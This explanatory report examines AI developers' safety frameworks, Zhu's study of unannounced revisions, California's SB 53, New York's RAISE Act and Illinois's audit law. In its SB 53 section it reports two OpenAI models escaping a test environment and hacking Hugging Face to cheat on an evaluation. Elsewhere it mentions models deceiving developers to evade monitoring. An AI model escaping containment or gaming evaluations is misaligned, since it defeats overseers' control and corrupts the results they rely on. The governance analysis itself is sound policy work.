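| Identifying risks | Known dangers, unforeseen dangers, how harm could come about | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Security, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, audits, openness | 20% | 75% |

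Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that most developers could promise much more than they do. This comparison slightly overstates what they could promise because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can easily make an ambitious promise that it doesn't expect to have to keep.

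Most frameworks set out how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but they were much weaker on the standard that decision has to meet. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and terms such as "severe" often had no measurable condition attached. Nine of the twelve frameworks had no provision for searching for dangers outside the categories they listed. No developer promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

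These scores measure the text of the frameworks against a deliberately high bar. A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the researchers disclose.

A score applies only to the version assessed. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues noticed that two other developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, weakened some commitments during the study without a clear explanation. For instance, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but later wrote that it "may" do so.

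### How Zhu traced the changes

To measure this, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. The collection has 43 documents, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Meta replaced its framework this way in early 2025, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones.

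Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version of their safety framework. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment from the old text to the new one and looking for commitments that appeared only in the new text. This produced 710 commitments to classify. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording that ranges from "must" to "may".

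A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a result

Rewording at the same strength doesn't count as a material change, and neither does moving a paragraph. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, which could be a changelog (a list of changes), an announcement or a marked-up copy. The comparison has three possible results.

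- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that this commitment, or a recognisable group containing it, had changed in this direction. Meta's changelog recorded that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** the account names the commitment or its group but leaves out the direction or the substance. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only an adjustment to the "update cadence".
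- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change at all. OpenAI's first framework included a promise to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covered this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's account. It comes in two forms, because partly announced changes could reasonably go either way:

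- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its safety framework was the largest revision in the study. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and left 27 unmentioned. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 58/86, or about 67%. Counting only unmentioned changes gives a lenient rate of 27/86, or about 31%.

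Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words and openly explained the most controversial change, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. But the account didn't mention that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and the account didn't direct readers there.

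### What the study found

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
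| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu leaves them out of the rate because there was nothing to compare the changes with. This makes the industry look somewhat better, since counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

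Longer explanations didn't clearly help. The strict rate tended to be lower when a developer listed more separate items, and word count made less difference. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only eight revisions.

Zhu also found that, across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 commitments that were new in the later version. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all material changes. These counts can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because that depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

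On the strict reading, which counts vaguely described changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Most of the gap on the strict reading therefore comes from developers describing weakenings vaguely more often than strengthenings.

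Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific between versions. Version 2.0 set it at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", which version 3.0 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The 2x figure was only an example, but it gave outsiders something to measure against. The threshold also narrowed from models that could be used to accelerate research this way to models that have been. In its announcement, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI also removed a numerical standard. It had tied deployment to a dishonesty rate below 50% on a particular test, which was lax but checkable, and replaced this with a general criterion for acceptable risk.

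### How far the figures can be trusted

No second person classified the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified them first under Zhu's direction, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases. The later checks also relied on Claude models. Agreement between models shows that the instructions are clear enough to follow, but not that a human lawyer would reach the same answers. It is also a little awkward that Anthropic's model helped to assess Anthropic, although Zhu has released the texts and classifications for anyone to check.

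The hardest judgement was whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced". Two further Claude models classified a sample of fifty, and on this question their agreement with Zhu was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. An earlier round of review had moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced". Over the whole review, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, and the lenient rate could change again if other people classified the changes.

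The rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides a document. If one paragraph contains three promises and the changelog mentions the paragraph only in general terms, counting each promise separately adds three unannounced changes instead of one. Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections as the unit, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

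Eight revisions from six companies are too few to show much about which form of account works best. It is also unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has measured other industries' standards in the same way. Counting any mixed change as a weakening matters less than it might, since the share of weakenings is still 70% without the mixed cases.

Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a changelog may be proud of the new parts and describe those best. They may also think in themes ("we made the safeguards less prescriptive") and overlook the individual promises under each theme. Either way, outsiders get the same incomplete account.

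### Why developers loosened their commitments

Some of the loosening came with reasons. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. This breach led it to extend the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of past versions that a tight deadline could lead to rushed and worse testing, which is a plausible reason for a weaker rule.

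The reasons for version 3.0 were more far-reaching. Under the previous version, Anthropic would stop training a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security in place. Under version 3.0, it commits to delay when it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement.

Anthropic had found the thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for the most capable models might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which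 RAND, a research institute, describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It added a public roadmap of safety goals and will grade itself on them. It also added risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

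Uncertain tests are a good reason to redesign a threshold, but they aren't by themselves a reason to continue development, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was in doubt. Competition is the stronger argument for dropping the pause, because if one careful company stops, less careful ones continue and the world may be no safer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes on balance that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will treat the change as an excuse.

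Competition had already shaped other frameworks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April 2025 revision let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI explained the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards and that the new version had stronger requirements for showing that they work.

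Several developers now measure their own risk partly against what others have released. This avoids the penalty that a fixed threshold can impose on the company that respects it, but it also means that one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. OpenAI is changing its rules again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were reaching critical levels that it had mostly drawn up in 2023, Axios reported.

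### A duty to list every change

California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that developers could satisfy both with the kind of general description that left a third of changes only partly announced. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text. For the DeepMind threshold, an entry might read: "AI research acceleration: removed the example of 2x and the 2020–2024 baseline; now applies only after actual use. Weaker."

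DeepMind might dispute the last word. The developer would also have to decide which changes are material, and it would be most tempted to leave out the ones a regulator would most want to see. Still, an outsider could point to a missing or wrong entry as a specific error, whereas it is hard to prove that a general explanation is incomplete.

Zhu suggests that a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would automatically satisfy the duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries either failed to identify two of them or described them only vaguely. Anthropic had told readers that its two main clarifications did not significantly change the policy's substance.

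Zhu acknowledges that a redline has weaknesses too. It marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, and it doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. For two of the five changes in version 3.1, Anthropic didn't state in writing which it was. A redline alone therefore doesn't meet the duty as Zhu words it. After a complete rewrite, it would help readers even less, because almost every line would be marked. The two forms work better together because the redline shows that the list is complete, and the list explains what the edits mean.

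Readers also need the earlier versions of a framework so that they can check a company's list of changes. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents for their legal duties alongside their voluntary frameworks; OpenAI (2026) issued its Frontier Governance Framework in May. Anthropic's equivalent had reached its fourth version by July 2026. Its changelog covered all four versions, but the company had removed the first three from the site. A duty to list changes would therefore have to include a duty to keep earlier versions online.

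## California's SB 53: a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

Before 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little more than bad press. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires a developer to write its own framework, publish it, and follow it. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

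### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

In 2024, before SB 53, both chambers of California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and undergo an outside audit every year (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

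Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims about it.

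In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to put this into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft that required yearly outside audits to verify that developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final Act does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

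Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

### Who has to do what

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute's full text, defines a frontier model as a general model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

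| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Regular summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them | Report them |
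| False or misleading statements | Ban covers catastrophic risk and how the company manages it | Ban also covers compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Also an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row is odd because a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The law also separates large developers from smaller ones by revenue rather than funding, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would have the lighter duties.

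Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
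- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

Unequal error rates between groups of people, the original subject of model cards, fall outside this definition.

### The framework and the transparency report

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model gets around oversight while the developer uses it internally.

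The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the Act sets no minimum standard. A company could probably comply by writing that it decides case by case whether to commission an outside assessment. But if it writes that it will always commission one, it has to do so.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so for up to a month the published version may include commitments the company has already dropped.

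A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic product information: the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, which the biggest companies were already publishing.

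The Act doesn't require a summary of results to include the pass marks, the number of attempts or a description of the failures, so a developer might comply with little more than "our model passed 98 per cent of our safety tests".

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

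### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Large developers send some information to the state instead of the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they give the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Every frontier developer also has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

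- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

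Under this definition, only deception can trigger a report before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would apparently have nothing to report.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names, so there are no official figures yet. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office does not have to review their reports.

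### Whistleblowers and penalties

The Act gives no state agency a right to inspect a developer or repeat its tests, so employees are the state's most likely source of information about a hidden breach. The Act protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Their employer may not prevent or punish their reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

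The rules of proof favour employees. If employees show that speaking up probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The weakness of the whistleblower protections is that few people qualify for them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who comes across a suppressed test result while building a product feature would not be covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

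Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company goes without a required safeguard for 30 days, a court could find one violation or 30.

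### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was at this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one test of 15 simulated network attacks, the model succeeded in 80%, up from 53% for its predecessor.

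A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

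The disagreement is about the High cybersecurity row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards.

| Column | The relevant entry |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical restraints could compromise its ability to manage every other risk |
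| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company |

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column by itself. On that reading, a model at the High level needs misalignment safeguards, because the column doesn't make them depend on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

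OpenAI says the misalignment safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column of the same row, which arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, so it didn't need the safeguards. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

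A second table in the framework, which lists abilities that OpenAI is still researching, gives OpenAI some support. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. That entry would be largely redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating there already required those safeguards. But the safeguards column helps the Midas Project, because OpenAI's drafters wrote other conditions into it. The misuse entry applies to "external deployment" and the misalignment entry to "large-scale internal deployment", so the column was the obvious place to put an autonomy condition. On the plain wording, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument, though not by a wide margin.

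OpenAI also had a problem on its own reading, because it had to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card says that GPT-5.3-Codex has "improved long-horizon autonomy" and that OpenAI could not rule out the model automating a cyberattack from start to finish. This description is very close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when it rated the model's hacking ability, but not when it assessed the model's autonomy.

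Some evidence also supported OpenAI's conclusion. The model failed three of the 15 simulated attacks and solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Still, Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

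The disputed safeguard applies to large-scale use inside the company, so a public release alone might not trigger it. If the case went to court, the Attorney General would have to find out how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which outsiders can't see.

### Reading an engineers' table as law

OpenAI wrote this table to plan its own work, and a colleague who finds a cell unclear can ask the person who wrote it. A judge would need a rule for resolving the ambiguity, and SB 53 doesn't provide one for frameworks. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also often interpret penalties narrowly, which would help it. The Act tells courts to construe it liberally, but that instruction covers the statute and doesn't clearly extend to a document written by a company.

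Even the heading of the safeguards column could cause a legal dispute, because it reads "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" while the entries under it begin with "Require". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody can violate a guideline, and the state's lawyers could reply that "require" has its ordinary meaning.

Claiming ambiguity would help OpenAI more against some charges than others. If the Attorney General accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement about its compliance, the company could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Act contains no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so on that charge the court would have to decide what the table means.

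OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the cell before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

OpenAI was open to this accusation because it had made a fairly specific promise. Critics would have had nothing to quote from a company that had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards." Unfortunately, the Act punishes broken commitments but not vague ones, so a cautious legal department will be tempted to make the next version of its framework vaguer.

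Developers now write separate documents to meet their legal duties, so in a future case a court may first have to decide whether the Act also enforces promises that appear only in a developer's voluntary framework. The statute defines a framework by its purpose, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a promise may be enforceable even if the company put it in a different document.

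The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public in the ten months since. It therefore remains unclear what the clause means and how precise the state expects a framework to be.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past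 its own internal red lines*, 2026).

The Act names three dangers, one of which is a model escaping its developer's control. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for an incident report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The Act's definitions help explain this result. The attack apparently caused no death or injury, which rules out the entry on loss of control, and it was not a catastrophe on the Act's scale. That leaves deception of the developer, but breaking out through a software flaw is not clearly deception, and prosecutors would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The first serious event was a near miss, and California's definition, written for disasters, excludes most near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes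 and often have the same causes.

Wiener made much the same point to Pho's readers in political terms, arguing that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety testing and a working shutdown procedure. No one can know whether those requirements would have stopped this attack, since it happened during testing.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as break-ins to computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

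Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suspected that this would also protect OpenAI from competition. Monitoring takes staff, software and computing power, and OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An established company can bear these costs and delays more easily than a new one. OpenAI had made the same argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom about the burden of state rules on early-stage teams.

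The suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the burden would fall on OpenAI's biggest rivals, which can also afford it. OpenAI would gain a real competitive advantage if California extended the duties to smaller companies. Kimura conceded that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI. OpenAI's motive is weak evidence of whether the proposal is good, and the proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

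### Choices that California still has to make

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, and argue that it should not be treated as final. They identify three decisions that will shape how the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how the state sorts information about incidents. Two people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, as the study discloses.

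California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour keeping training compute as the measure, even though it is becoming a worse guide to danger. The Department can only recommend changes, so the statutory threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature changes it.

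The Act doesn't define how much detail a framework must contain. It penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", which might let the Attorney General challenge a framework with too little detail. If the state demands very little, frameworks may contain only general statements. If it demands specific thresholds and tests, it starts to write the companies' safety policies for them, and it will need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. As a middle course, the state could require each commitment to specify what triggers it, who has to act, and any exceptions. OpenAI could then have kept whichever rule it preferred, and both sides would have known what that rule was.

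SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, so most of the sorting currently happens before a report reaches the state. A wider definition would capture near misses, but it would also bring in many trivial events, especially if developers reported everything to be safe. The Office of Emergency Services would then need technical staff to pick out the reports that call for action within hours and to recognise patterns that no single developer could see, such as the same kind of escape at three companies.

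All three decisions raise the question of who verifies the industry's claims. The Act gives the state little power to do so, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as giving government bodies that power. The state can read what developers send it, listen to whistleblowers and go to court, but it can't order a test.

Newsom now wants to change this. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations under which the state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the other main proposals:

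- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- power for the state to order an emergency shutdown
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

These are recommendations, and most of them would need new legislation. They would also bring back much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### New York's RAISE Act

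New York has followed California's model. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Large frontier developers must also register with the state, which has already opened registration. SB 53 has no register, so California has to work out which companies the law covers. A 72-hour report will often be incomplete, but it reaches officials while they may still be able to help, and the developer can supply the details later.

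The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a similar one in Illinois and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Unlike the other two, the Illinois law also requires developers to give outside auditors access.

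## Outside audits: the Illinois law and the missing audit criteria

Under the laws of California and New York, outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word that it follows its own safety framework. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

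Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents developers write about themselves to independent verification. How much an audit verifies depends on its criteria, and Illinois left most of those to the developer.

### What an audit needs

Outside AI audits are usually compared to the audit of a company's accounts. The accountant needs access to the ledgers, independence from the client, and a criterion, which comes from accounting standards that the company didn't write. The accountant then gives an opinion in a standard form. The opinion is "clean" if the accounts follow the standards, and the accountant can qualify it or refuse to give one if the company withholds evidence. If the opinion is wrong, investors may be able to sue, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can punish the accounting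 firm.

Financial audits still fail, as when Arthur Andersen signed off on the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for organisations that assess AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients are prone to such failures. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that a clean audit opinion rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

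AI models are harder to audit than financial accounts. Accounts cover a year that has ended, but developers keep changing their models and the filters and hidden instructions around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but nobody outside the developer holds a record of what a model can do, so the auditor has to test the model. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A developer also runs many models at once, so an auditor may assess the best-known product correctly but miss a riskier model that only staff use.

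The biggest difference is in the audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues found none for frontier AI that are generally accepted, and none that are detailed enough.

### What the Illinois Act requires

The Act copies much of California's SB 53, including the definition of a large frontier developer, so the audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days to comply with the audit requirement.

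The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one of its sections. That section contains the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, to publish a transparency report with each new model, to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and to avoid misleading statements. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

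The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. It can insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no notes or copies. The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge
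- the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may still keep its redactions, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does.

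Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report or breaking its own framework. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who gives a careless opinion. It also doesn't list refusing an auditor access to evidence as a separate violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without that evidence is not the audit the law requires.

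### A clean opinion on a weak framework

The auditor mostly checks whether the developer follows its own framework. As in California, the law sets no minimum standard for the commitments in a framework. The framework must, however, describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The auditor can therefore apply outside standards, but only as far as the developer chooses to adopt them.

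Suppose one company promises that outside specialists will spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from each new model, and a second promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". The first company's specialists spend only 150 hours, so its auditor reports a deviation. The second company considers external testing, decides against it, and gets a clean audit opinion. Anyone judging the companies by these opinions would wrongly conclude that the second was more careful.

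The same problem arises with real companies. SaferAI's scores for twelve published frameworks varied widely, yet the companies with the highest and lowest scores could both receive a clean audit opinion. That opinion would show that a company does what it promised, which is useful to know, but not that the promise was adequate.

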